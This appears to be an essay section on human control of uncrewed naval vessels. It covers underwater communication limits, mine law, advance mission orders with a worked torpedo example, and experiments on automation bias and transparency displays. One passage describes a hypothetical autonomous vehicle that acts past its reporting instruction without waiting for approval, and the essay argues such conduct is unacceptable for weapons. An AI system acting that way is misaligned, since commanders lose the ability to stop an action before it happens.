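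Sea tests before the order examined how well the competing vessels perceived their surroundings, followed the international collision rules and coped with a long mission, according to Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026). These abilities are worth testing after a summer in which one boat ran over another. The published list of tests is incomplete, and it includes no test of whether investigators could work out from the vessels' records who or what had given a command. The head of the Navy praised the new vessels as a platform for "rapidly integrating new sensors, weapons, and other mission payloads". Each addition may bring another supplier with its own log, so the Navy should settle how to combine those logs before it installs the weapons.

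## Underwater vehicles out of contact and orders written in advance

An underwater vehicle loses its radio link every time it dives, so its owners must plan for hours or days when nobody can see what its sensors detect or order it to stop. A surface boat, by contrast, loses its link when something goes wrong or an enemy interferes.

### Why live supervision fails

Seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. A radio signal falls to about 37% of its strength over every 250/√f metres of water, where f is the frequency in hertz. For a ship's ordinary VHF radio, at 156 million hertz, that distance is 2 cm. At 20,000 hertz, in the band navies use to reach submarines, it is about 1.8 m, so a very powerful transmitter can reach an antenna 10 or 20 metres down. Such transmitters need enormous masts ashore. They send text slowly, and the vehicle cannot reply by the same means.

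Sound carries much further, at about 1,500 metres a second. A message to a vehicle 15 km away takes ten seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another ten. The reply also has to be short. At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate at that distance, a sonar image of 50 kilobytes (400,000 bits) takes 400 seconds to send. In that time a ship moving at 10 knots travels more than 2 km, so the image would no longer show the supervisor where the ship is.

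An enemy with underwater microphones can also hear the vehicle's reply and may work out where it came from. Stealth is often the reason for sending a vehicle under water, so a supervisor who asks for frequent reports may defeat the purpose of the mission. A cable, which some torpedoes trail, avoids this but limits the range and can break. The vehicle can also come up and raise an antenna, but someone may spot it.

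### The naval mine

Navies have used weapons they cannot recall for well over a century. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, whoever owns the vessel. The people who lay it make all the judgements beforehand, by choosing where to put it and how long it will stay dangerous.

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 drifted loose and kept sinking civilian vessels after the fighting ended. Hague Convention VIII, adopted in 1907, forbids unanchored automatic contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. States that use anchored mines must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make the mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs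 allow. After the war, each state must remove its own mines and tell its former enemy where it anchored mines off that enemy's coast.

These rules cover most of what a commander can still decide after giving up the power to recall a weapon: its location, how long it stays armed, when it disables itself and what warning others receive. The duty to disclose positions also depends on someone having recorded them. But the convention bans mining an enemy's coast and ports only when the "sole object" is to intercept commercial shipping, so a state can escape the ban by naming a second purpose. It also covers only contact mines, while many later mines respond to a ship's sound or magnetic field. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them.

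A mine keeps no log, which makes review difficult. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines there, and experts judged from their condition that they had been laid recently. The International Court of Justice never established who laid them. In 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have mined waters so near its closely watched coast without its knowledge, and it had warned no one. This circumstantial evidence was enough to hold a state responsible, but it did not show who chose the spot or what that person knew about the ship traffic.

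### The case against control under water

In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningful human control cannot work in some uses at sea. They start from the "responsibility gap", where it seems right to blame someone for a harm but nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. They think meaningful human control is the only remedy developed so far. In their view, it works only if a person takes part in every ethically important decision the system makes and has the expertise to evaluate those decisions. Deciding only when and how to use the system is not enough, because the person then has no control over the choices it makes after deployment.

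The technical barrier, described above, is that an operator cannot supervise each decision without a fast and reliable link. Albrecht and colleagues also see a conceptual barrier that would remain even with a perfect link. People build highly autonomous systems to gain speed and accuracy and to do without an operator. If they put an operator back, either the system slows down to wait for a real judgement or the operator approves decisions without properly assessing them.

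They argue that if responsibility gaps are unacceptable for weapons, then fully autonomous weapons are unjustified, and navies should use software only to advise people or to take over tasks that are not ethically critical. They would accept highly autonomous vehicles for less sensitive work if the owners could show that the vehicles were safe enough.

They are right about the technical barrier, but it blocks only control during the mission, not the decisions a commander made beforehand. Their wider conclusion depends on the claim that decisions about when and how to use a system don't count as meaningful control. Mines make that claim hard to accept. If a navy mined a ferry route and a ferry sank, few people would say that nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Even though no one chose that particular ferry, the minelayers knew that ferries used the route and that a mine could sink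 one.

Albrecht and colleagues' claim is more convincing for software that is less predictable than a mine. They have in mind systems that find their own solutions to unexpected problems in unknown surroundings. Nobody can fully predict what such a system will do, so a commander who launches one does not really know what they are authorising. The argument is strong against a vehicle that devises its own tactics, but weak against one with a short list of permitted actions in well-surveyed water.

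The conceptual barrier also seems lower than they suggest. They write that meaningful human control loses its applicability wherever removing human operators is an advantage in itself, for safety or other reasons. But a navy can take people off a vessel and still leave the decisions to them, as Ukraine does when its pilots steer explosive boats from a van. Where the advantage is speed or stealth, constant supervision would destroy it, but limits set in advance would not, since a vehicle can stay inside an assigned area without waiting or transmitting anything. Such limits do reduce flexibility, because the vehicle must ignore a good target a mile outside the area.

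### Orders that people and machines can both read

If people have to exercise control before launch, they do so mostly through the order. The Naval Postgraduate School in California has worked on such orders since it began building underwater vehicles in the early 1990s. For its first vehicle, Phoenix, researchers tried to reproduce a submarine captain's reasoning in software. Phoenix performed well at sea, but they realised that nobody can, in general, prove reasoning of that kind correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used a simpler scheme in which the outcome of each step determines the next. They could then check every possible outcome to confirm that the mission did what they intended.

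Neither vehicle's software had ethical constraints. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a method for adding them. Raytheon, an American missile maker, funded the study and employed Wu.

Planners divide the mission into phases, such as launching, searching and returning. Each phase can end in success, failure or an "exception", which includes an actual or impending breach of an ethical constraint. The order specifies what the vehicle does after each outcome. After a successful launch it starts its search, after a failed one it tries to recover from the fault, and after an exception it might hold its position and wait for instructions.

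The planners write all this in a structured vocabulary based on naval terms, which an officer can read and software can convert into commands for different vehicles. The approving officer should be able to say that they understand the mission or, equivalently, that their own team could carry it out. This checks whether the plan is legible before launch, while the officer still has time to ask questions.

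Software then translates the order into an ontology, a formal description of the mission's goals, constraints and vehicles and how they relate. Standard tools can search it for contradictions and missing prerequisites. Because each phase has only three possible outcomes, a mission of eight phases without repetition has at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences of outcomes, and a computer can check all of them. This maximum does not apply if phases can repeat, because a vehicle that searches until it finds something may search forever. Every loop therefore needs a condition that ends it, such as a deadline or a low battery.

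Next the planners run the mission in a simulator that models how the vehicle moves through water, and revise the order if the simulated mission goes wrong. The commander then signs the order digitally, and the vehicle carries it out. Brutzman and colleagues propose that ships keep a tamper-resistant ledger of every signed message they send or receive. If an enemy captured a vehicle and made it attack a neutral ship, the ledger would help the commander prove that they had never ordered the attack. The ledger would not show what the vehicle's sensors detected, but the same vocabulary can also hold the data the vehicle records during the mission, which would let a reviewer compare the order with what happened, phase by phase.

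### Four missions, mostly on paper

The study applies the method to four missions of increasing difficulty:

- **Sailor overboard.** A vehicle finds a sailor in the water near the ship and stays close until rescuers arrive. The crew can take over at any moment.
- **Lifeboat.** A vehicle tracks a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon. Contact may fail, so the order must state in advance what the vehicle does by default.
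- **Pirates.** An armed vehicle catches up with small boats attacking a merchant ship, warns them and may attack. A person must confirm who they are and order any lethal force.
- **Hospital ship.** An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's radar signals. In one version the vehicles react to the signals at once and attack, which is a war crime. In the other they compare the signals with other evidence of the ship's identity and need human permission to fire, so they report the threat and search for the real enemy.

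Brutzman and colleagues ran an eight-phase version of the sailor mission interactively in two programming languages. They claim simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions, but also write that demonstrations of the method "are now needed for all missions". They left sea trials and automatic testing of every possible sequence to future work. Their conclusion that people can keep control over long distances, even against an enemy who jams and deceives, goes well beyond these results.

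The missions also leave out the hardest case, a vehicle that uses lethal force while out of contact. The project set out to study the supervision of undersea weapons, but all four missions concern people or vessels on the surface. Both armed missions require a person's permission before the vehicle uses lethal force, so a vehicle out of contact could not fire. The rule is sensible, and the method may be a good way to enforce it. The design would also allow a commander to give permission in advance, but none of the missions tries this, so the study provides no evidence that a written order can replace a person's judgement when the vehicle is out of contact.

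An order to attack warships and spare hospital ships passes a consistency check even if the vehicle cannot tell the two apart. Someone still has to test the sensors and the software that classifies ships, and Brutzman and colleagues accept machine learning for classification only if navies apply it carefully.

### Directives and command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" that a commander would sign before sending an autonomous system out of reach. She models it on the advance care directives in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The control directive would describe the vehicle, the conditions it needs, the missions and limits the commander authorises and the records it must keep for later review. It would also separate the functions the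 manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander is responsible for. That could help with tracing, which fails when engineers and commanders each leave part of the responsibility to the other.

Devitt pays unusual attention to slow missions. Even with a perfect link, no supervisor can concentrate for days on a vehicle crossing an empty ocean at a few knots. She suggests simulating such missions at a faster pace before launch, so that the commander can follow the vehicle's choices. The commander could then see a long patrol's difficult moments in an afternoon.

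A medical directive is invalid if the patient signed it on misleading or insufficient information. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the facts likewise cannot bear full moral responsibility. A reviewer would therefore need the commander's briefing as well as the signed directive.

She takes seriously a warning from her own analogy, that medical directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter because illness is complicated and conditions near death change quickly. She answers that navies can confine a machine to a few functions, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement. A reviewer can then at least know what the vehicle was supposed to do. But a submerged vehicle that cannot deviate from its orders will carry them out even when they no longer make sense, whereas a doctor or relative may notice that a medical directive no longer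 fits the situation and ask what the patient would have wanted.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. They want to replace the demand for human control with a demand for human command, modelled on how many Western armies treat junior officers. A commander states the mission's purpose and limits, and the subordinate works out how to achieve that purpose. They argue that constant control contradicts the point of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. Devitt would have the commander approve a bounded set of actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine interpret what the commander wants. They would shape its choices through constraints and preferences, without trying to predict everything it will do, and would hold the military unit accountable through its existing structures.

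"Command" is probably the more accurate word for what a person does with a submerged vehicle, but using it doesn't make the vehicle easier to predict. A commander who cannot predict the vehicle has trouble judging in advance whether its attacks will be lawful. In reply to worries about responsibility, Hepworth and colleagues point out that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, but it may be that nobody in the chain understood what the weapon would do. An investigator can also ask a lieutenant why they departed from the plan, whereas a machine can provide at best a log, which may not explain the choice.

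### A worked order

Suppose a navy at war wants to keep enemy submarines out of a patch of deep water. It sends an uncrewed vehicle with one torpedo and this order:

- **Area:** search a square with sides of 10 nautical miles.
- **Time limit:** search from 06:00 to 18:00, then disarm the torpedo and return.
- **Permission:** fire once at a submerged submarine if its sound matches recordings of the enemy's submarine class with a score of at least 0.95. Never fire at anything on the surface.
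- **Abort rule:** come up every two hours to listen for a radio message. Disarm and return if the message is a recall, if no message renews the permission, or if the vehicle no longer knows its position to within half a mile.

The first draft of the order might contain three mistakes. First, it tells the vehicle to stay below 30 metres throughout, which contradicts the instruction to come up and listen. A consistency check should find this. Second, the area limit applies to the vehicle but not to its torpedo, which could run for miles beyond the edge. This contradicts nothing in the order, so the check would miss it, but the planners might notice it in simulation if they looked at where the torpedoes went. Third, the draft doesn't account for a neutral neighbour having bought submarines of the enemy's class. No check or simulation will reveal this unless someone knows about the purchase and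 includes a neutral submarine in the test.

The planners fix the first two mistakes and miss the third. At 11:20 the vehicle detects a submarine, scores the match at 0.97 and sinks it. The submarine was neutral. A reviewer would need a record from each step:

| Step | Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the order | Drafts, briefing papers, reasons for each limit | Whether the commander knew about the neutral submarines or should have asked |
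| Consistency check | The version checked, any warnings and who dismissed them | Whether the commander signed the version that passed |
| Simulation | Every case tried, including failures | Whether anyone tested a neutral submarine |
| Signature and launch | Signed order, time, software version and sound recordings loaded | Who authorised the attack and what they authorised |
| Radio checks | Time, position and messages sent and received | Whether the permission was still valid at 11:20 |
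| Firing | Original sound, match score, estimated position and its likely error, result for each condition | Whether the vehicle followed the order and identified the class correctly |
| Return | Full log, or an account of how the navy lost it | Whether any part of the record is missing |

The firing record alone would make the attack look faultless, since the vehicle met every condition and identified the class correctly. The mistake shows only in the briefing papers and the list of simulated cases. These also help to show that the commander could have moved the search area or sent the vehicle only to report, without permission to fire. A higher match score would have made no difference, because both navies' submarines sound alike.

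Most of these records stay ashore, where the navy can preserve them. But the vehicle carries the original sound recording and the record of its position, which matter most if someone disputes what it detected. Both would be lost if the enemy sank the vehicle on its way home. The vehicle could send a brief summary at the next radio check, or release a buoy carrying a copy of the log. A torpedo would destroy its own log in the attack, as an explosive boat does.

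### When circumstances change

An order that was sound when the commander signed it can become wrong while the vehicle is out of contact. Suppose a commander signs an order at 05:00, the vehicle last listens for messages at 08:00, and a ceasefire begins at 09:10. The vehicle will not listen again until 10:00, so for 50 minutes it may still sink a submarine under a permission the commander would no longer give. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, but this commander cannot do so until the vehicle next listens for messages.

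More detailed orders help only with changes that the writer foresaw and the vehicle can detect. A vehicle can detect the sound of an approaching ship and hold its fire, but it cannot detect a ceasefire while out of contact. Devitt raises another case, in which an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat carrying its own country's citizens, and helping them would reveal its position. Orders that do not mention rescue in effect rule it out, perhaps without anyone having considered the matter.

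More frequent radio checks shorten the delay. With a check every two hours, news reaches the vehicle up to two hours late, and one hour late on average. If each check takes 15 minutes, the vehicle spends an eighth of its time near the surface. A check every half-hour would cut the average delay to 15 minutes, but the vehicle would spend half its time near the surface and give the enemy four times as many chances to find it.

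The renewal rule matters as much as the interval between checks. Under the order above, the vehicle must stop if it receives no renewal at a check, so its permission can never outlast the next check. If it could carry on without a renewal, a jammed or mistimed recall would leave it armed until 18:00. An enemy could therefore stop the vehicle by jamming the messages, as with surface boats that abort when they lose contact.

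*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal software, mainly for companies and governments, that would check an AI agent's acts against its authority and log the results. It would also record how long the agent takes to stop after someone withdraws that authority. Before launching a submerged weapon, the commander should know and explicitly accept the longest this delay could be, because any attack during it would be based on an out-of-date judgement.

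The alternative is to let the machine adapt. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional land vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's report fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate would show.

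Later approval is probably enough for an ambulance, since the commander could still have ordered the vehicle back. But a weapon that behaved the same way would be relaxing a limit when nobody could object, and approval after a torpedo has hit cannot replace the judgement that should have come before it. The order to the ambulance was also ambiguous, because an instruction to report a delay does not make clear whether the subordinate must wait for an answer. An order for an armed vehicle should specify which limits the vehicle may relax while out of contact, and these should not include the limits on whom it may attack.

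Giving even a strict order requires more from a commander than approving a single attack, because they have to judge every submarine that might enter the square and match the recordings before the next radio check. A commander with good information about who operates there might manage that for two hours in deep water, but nobody could do it for every ship that might pass through a busy strait in a day.

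## Experiments on whether people can check a machine's decisions

A person who must approve each attack, or who can stop one, is a useful safeguard only if they can tell the machine's good decisions from its bad ones. Researchers have tested this ability in simulators, laboratory tasks and surveys. The participants include ship's navigators, army pilots and military cadets, but many are university students.

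### When checking helps

Suppose a machine labels each contact "hostile" or "not hostile" and is right with probability p. A reviewer accepts or rejects each label, catching a share c of the machine's errors and wrongly overriding a share f of its correct answers. Together, the machine and the reviewer are right this often:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Human review improves on the machine alone only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if (1 − p)c > pf.

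A hypothetical machine with accuracy p = 0.90 gets 900 of 1,000 contacts right and 100 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors (c = 0.40) but wrongly changes 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05) fixes 40 errors and introduces 45, so accuracy falls to 89.5%. A reviewer with c = 0.70 and f = 0.04 fixes 70 errors and introduces 36, so accuracy rises to 93.4%.

Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only while p is below c/(c + f), which is 88.9% for the weaker reviewer and 94.6% for the better one. A reviewer who improves a mediocre machine's decisions may therefore make an excellent machine's decisions worse, unless they learn to override it less often.

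The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that the machine's errors are all attacks on civilians, that an override only means holding fire, and that a wrongful attack does twice the harm of a missed target. The weaker reviewer then prevents 80 units of harm and causes 45, so the navy should keep that reviewer. If a missile is approaching and an override leaves the ship undefended, a missed target may do more harm than a wrongful attack. The calculation also assumes that rejecting a wrong label yields the right one, but an officer who rejects "hostile" may still have to work out whether the contact is neutral, friendly or a false echo.

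### What the displays show

In this field, "transparency" means information about how a machine works that helps an operator understand and predict its behaviour. Many experiments follow a three-level model from the US Army Research Laboratory. At level 1 the operator sees the machine's goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds the reasons for that action, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty.

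Mercado, Chen and colleagues ran an early test, described in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants sent uncrewed vehicles on missions, and a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a back-up. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. When given more information, participants used the advice more accurately, without reporting a heavier workload or taking longer to decide.

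A group led from the University of Western Australia has since run a series of similar experiments. In one, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions. On each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. They weighed travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and adjusted for conditions such as rain on the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

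The basic display showed how heavily the aid weighted each criterion. The full display also showed which vehicle the aid rated higher on each criterion, which conditions it had included and their predicted effects. If the aid had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph but still on the map, so an attentive student could spot the error.

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) arranges the information differently for ships. The simplest version of its radar display shows what the collision-avoidance system has decided, including its planned track for the next 18 minutes and the letters "GW" if it plans to give way. A fuller version adds the system's analysis, marking the ship on a collision course in red and showing where the system's own vessel has room to manoeuvre. The fullest also marks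 every object the system has detected and shows the condition of its sensors.

The designers put the decision first because they thought a supervisor needs to know whether the system can avoid a collision before asking how it reached its answer. That order is sensible for navigation. But the operators on the Gettysburg most needed to know that their IFF was malfunctioning, and this design shows sensor condition only in its fullest version. A weapon display should probably always show sensor condition.

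### Explanations mostly reduce unnecessary overrides

In the 2024 student experiment, the full display made people better at accepting good advice but hardly any better at rejecting bad advice. Among students who saw no information about the aid's confidence, the share of correct advice they overrode fell from 15% with the basic display to 9% with the full one, while the share of errors they caught rose only from 72% to 73%. Putting these averages into the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 82% with the basic display and 86.5% with the full one. Correct decisions were also about a second faster with the full display.

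Before the experiment, the same students had completed 20 practice missions without any aid and chosen correctly 84% of the time. They did no better when they used the aid with the basic display, even though they had more practice by then.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments. The fuller display made people more accurate on average, reduced their workload and increased their trust. Accuracy improved because people accepted correct advice more often. They did not reject wrong advice significantly more often, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid. Tatasciore and colleagues also report that in an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, extra information led people to reject fewer of the aid's errors and made them less able to tell good advice from bad.

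For weapons, this result is less encouraging than the rise in accuracy suggests. When the machine proposes attacking the wrong target, a person can protect the victims only by catching the error. A navy could introduce a more detailed display and measure better overall performance while its operators still approved as many wrongful attacks as before.

Withholding the software's recommendation does not seem to help. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) found that people appeared to examine the extra information more closely when the software made no recommendation, but that the information improved their decisions only when it came with one.

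### Confident machines and reliable machines

Half the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They knew that these labels meant 60% and 90% confidence, and the labels were accurate. The table applies the review formula to the rates that Tatasciore and colleagues reported.

| Aid's stated confidence | Aid alone | Student with basic display | Student with full display |
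|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 81% (c = 0.74, f = 0.15) | 83% (c = 0.75, f = 0.11) |
| Highly confident | 90% | 86% (c = 0.62, f = 0.11) | 90% (c = 0.67, f = 0.07) |

Students' checking greatly improved the aid's low-confidence answers. On high-confidence answers, students with the basic display made the results worse, while those with the full display did about as well as the aid alone. The results in the lower row are less certain because each student saw only five high-confidence errors with each display.

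Students caught fewer errors when the aid was confident, which is reasonable since such errors are rare. But this means a human check is least likely to save a target that the software misidentifies with high confidence. Showing the confidence labels did not change overall accuracy, because students who rejected more of the doubtful advice also rejected more good advice. *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022) reports a similar result from a simple ship-collision task. People who followed the aid's advice passed other ships at safer distances, but seeing its confidence did not make them follow it more often or manoeuvre more safely.

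A machine's past record can have the same effect as stated confidence. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 participants an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. With the most detailed display, people rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong plans but only 65% of the more reliable aid's. This moderate difference (0.43 standard deviations) did not appear with a less detailed display.

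If p is the stated reliability, reviewers could override up to 41% of the weaker aid's correct answers before review did more harm than good, but only 7% of the stronger aid's. The true limits are a little lower, because the aids sometimes reached the right plan from faulty information and so were right slightly more often than their stated reliability. People therefore have to be much more selective about overriding a better machine, and they have fewer errors to learn from.

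### More to read, and sometimes more time

Some of the best evidence from professional mariners comes from *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), in which van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations where an automatic system was avoiding collision or grounding. Half the situations were simple and half were complex. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and inputs.

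More information improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without adding to their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning in both simple and complex traffic. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do. The researchers warned designers to be careful with such displays where time is short.

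The navigators had to interpret what the system was doing, so the results are more about its legibility than about whether they would have caught its errors. The same is true of the results in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023). In that study, navigators in a full ship simulator saw routes suggested by a mock-up system on an electronic chart, then answered questions about how trustworthy and understandable the system was. Their answers help designers, but a navigator may find the system trustworthy even when the route it suggests is wrong.

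Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 qualified Army aviators handle several computer tasks at once while software took over some of them at busy moments. When the display showed the automation's state and rationale, the aviators' workload rose. With a plainer display, they understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next. Both effects were large. The aviators also kept a better understanding of the situation when they chose whether to hand over a task than when the software took it.

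The results probably differ from those of the student experiments because the tasks were different. The students had only one decision to make, so the extra information replaced work they would otherwise have done in their heads, whereas the aviators had to read it in addition to their other work. An officer in a combat information center during an attack is more like the aviators. The Vincennes's air-warfare officer, for example, had radio duties while he handled the aircraft.

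The benefit of transparency may also depend on how much the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed nuclear plant crews in simulators. Transparency helped when automation ran individual components, but the researchers could not reproduce the benefit when automation ran whole procedures. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and likewise found that the effects were generally good but varied with the task and the type of machine.

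Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with explanations at selected moments or on request. The 2025 student experiments tested explanations on request, with disappointing results. The two groups, of 73 and 88 students, opened the fuller display on only 41% of missions, and 33 students never opened it. They opened it more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when the screen marked the mission as high-risk and a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make them more accurate than being given either the basic or the full display.

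This is a problem for designs that show the evidence only on request. People seem to look at it when they feel unsure, so it doesn't help them when they are confident but wrong. Weapon displays might work better if they always showed the few most important facts and left the rest on request. After the Vincennes shoot-down, Admiral Crowe suggested always showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

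Displays that open only on request have one advantage for investigators, because the software can log what the operator opened and for how long. If an operator gives approval after two seconds without opening any data, that is good evidence that nobody checked. Opening a display is weaker evidence that the operator did check, since they may not have taken it in.

### Who is prone to automation bias

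Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents identified aircraft using advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little more trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those with the most.

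If the pattern holds in navies, a short introductory course could make matters worse by giving people enough familiarity to trust the software but not enough to recognise its limits. The survey doesn't establish this, because it compared people with different backgrounds rather than testing the effects of training. People who seek out knowledge of AI may already be more careful.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets made their own identification first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

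The researchers think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. They are right to be cautious, because the cadets took the survey in May 2025, at least two years after the public did, and many people had gained experience of AI chatbots in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Their answers also had no serious consequences.

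The order of steps may matter as much as who the participants are. Someone who has already identified an aircraft can compare that identification with the machine's. On a warship, the software's label is usually on the screen before the officer has formed any view. For slower decisions, a navy could use the survey's order by asking the officer to record an identification before revealing the software's. Investigators could then compare the two and see whether the officer had changed their mind after seeing the software's label. This would take seconds that a ship under missile attack may not have.

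Kahn and colleagues also warn against the opposite fault, rejecting good automated advice. They cite Iran Air Flight 655, which they say Aegis had correctly identified as civilian, but the Fogarty report shows only that Aegis had recorded the aircraft's flight data correctly.

Experience alone does not protect people from automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defence, and concluded that the bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They look for remedies in a combination of training, design and organisational procedures.

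People's sense of control is also a poor guide to whether they have it. For *Trust your MUM*, Schmitz and Braun (2025) interviewed 21 potential operators of a large German underwater vehicle. The interviewees were more willing to hand over control if they kept a feeling of agency, even when they could not intervene. The sample was small and the vehicle is not a weapon, but an investigator should not treat an operator's report of feeling in charge as evidence that the operator had control.

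### Explanations that give the wrong reason

In the student experiments, the graph always showed the aid's actual calculation, so a student who found a missing rain symbol had found the real mistake. Engineers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually caused the output. States at the United Nations have argued over the word "explainable", but an explanation can be easy to understand without being faithful.

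Software that recognises objects in images may highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to its answer. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several highlighting methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a neural network's learned values with random ones, so it could no longer recognise objects. Some methods still produced nearly the same highlights, so those highlights could not have shown what the network had learned.

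A camera system might label a boat hostile because of its camouflage paint, but highlight a gun on the deck as the reason. It would have given the same label to a painted fishing boat with a winch in place of the gun. An officer who sees the gun could find the explanation convincing and approve the attack. Even faithful explanations make people more likely to agree with a machine, and an unfaithful one would probably do the same while hiding the system's reliance on paint, which the officer needed to know about to catch the error. It would also mislead an investigator who found it in the log and took it for the system's real reason.

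Engineers can test a supposed cause by changing it. If they edit out the gun and the label stays "hostile" with the same confidence, the gun was probably not the reason. They can run this test on many images before deployment. After a disputed attack, they can run it on the image from that attack if the navy has kept the original image and the exact version of the software. The officer has no time for such tests and must rely on someone having done them.

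### Movement that others can read

The people who most need to understand an uncrewed vessel may be on another ship, where they have no access to its displays and can only watch how it moves. Rule 8 of the 1972 international collision regulations already requires that when any vessel changes course or speed to avoid a collision, the change be large enough, if circumstances allow, for people on another vessel to notice readily by eye or on radar. Under the same rule, mariners should avoid a series of small changes.

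Software that looks for the most efficient route may avoid a collision through a series of two-degree turns. These add almost no distance, but the officer on the other ship cannot tell from them whether the vessel has detected their ship.

The roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave a formal account of this problem in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They call motion predictable if it is what an observer would expect when they already know the goal, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. They assume that observers expect efficient movement. In that case, the probability an observer assigns to a goal G, having watched the robot so far, is proportional to:

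(prior probability of G) × e^(−detour)

The detour is how much longer the trip to G is through the robot's present position than by the best route from the start. A path scores highly for legibility if the true goal becomes probable early.

Suppose an uncrewed vessel is bound for one of two channel entrances, both 10 miles ahead, one 2 miles to the left of its heading and the other 2 miles to the right. An observer at first thinks them equally likely, then judges an entrance about 2.7 times less likely for each mile the vessel's route would add to the direct trip there. If the vessel turns 11 degrees and steers straight for the right-hand entrance, the observer will be 62% sure of its destination after 4 miles. If it turns 30 degrees instead and corrects its course later, the observer will be 76% sure after the same distance, and the whole trip will be only a third of a mile longer.

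The wide turn is more legible but less predictable than the direct course. Dragan and colleagues confirmed the conflict between legibility and predictability in experiments. Rule 8 favours legibility, because the other ship has to decide what to do before the manoeuvre ends.

A bold manoeuvre also helps later review. Large merchant ships must carry voyage data recorders that save radar images, so a clear turn can leave a record of when the navy's vessel reacted. The navy doesn't control that record, and an investigator could compare the time it shows with the vessel's own log.

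Warships often have reasons to hide their intentions, and an armed vessel that makes its movements easy to read also makes them easy for the enemy to read. But the vessel can show that it is giving way to a tanker without revealing where it is going or why. Its movements show even less about whether it is about to fire. A fisherman who sees an uncrewed boat turn towards him cannot tell if it has mistaken him for an attacker.

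### From the laboratory to combat

Several features of the student experiments make checking look easier than it would be at sea. The aids were wrong on a fifth or a quarter of missions, often enough to keep people alert. Students learned after every mission whether they had been right, whereas a crew may never learn that a contact they let pass was hostile. Combat also involves high time pressure and competing tasks, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which fuller displays did not make up for either.

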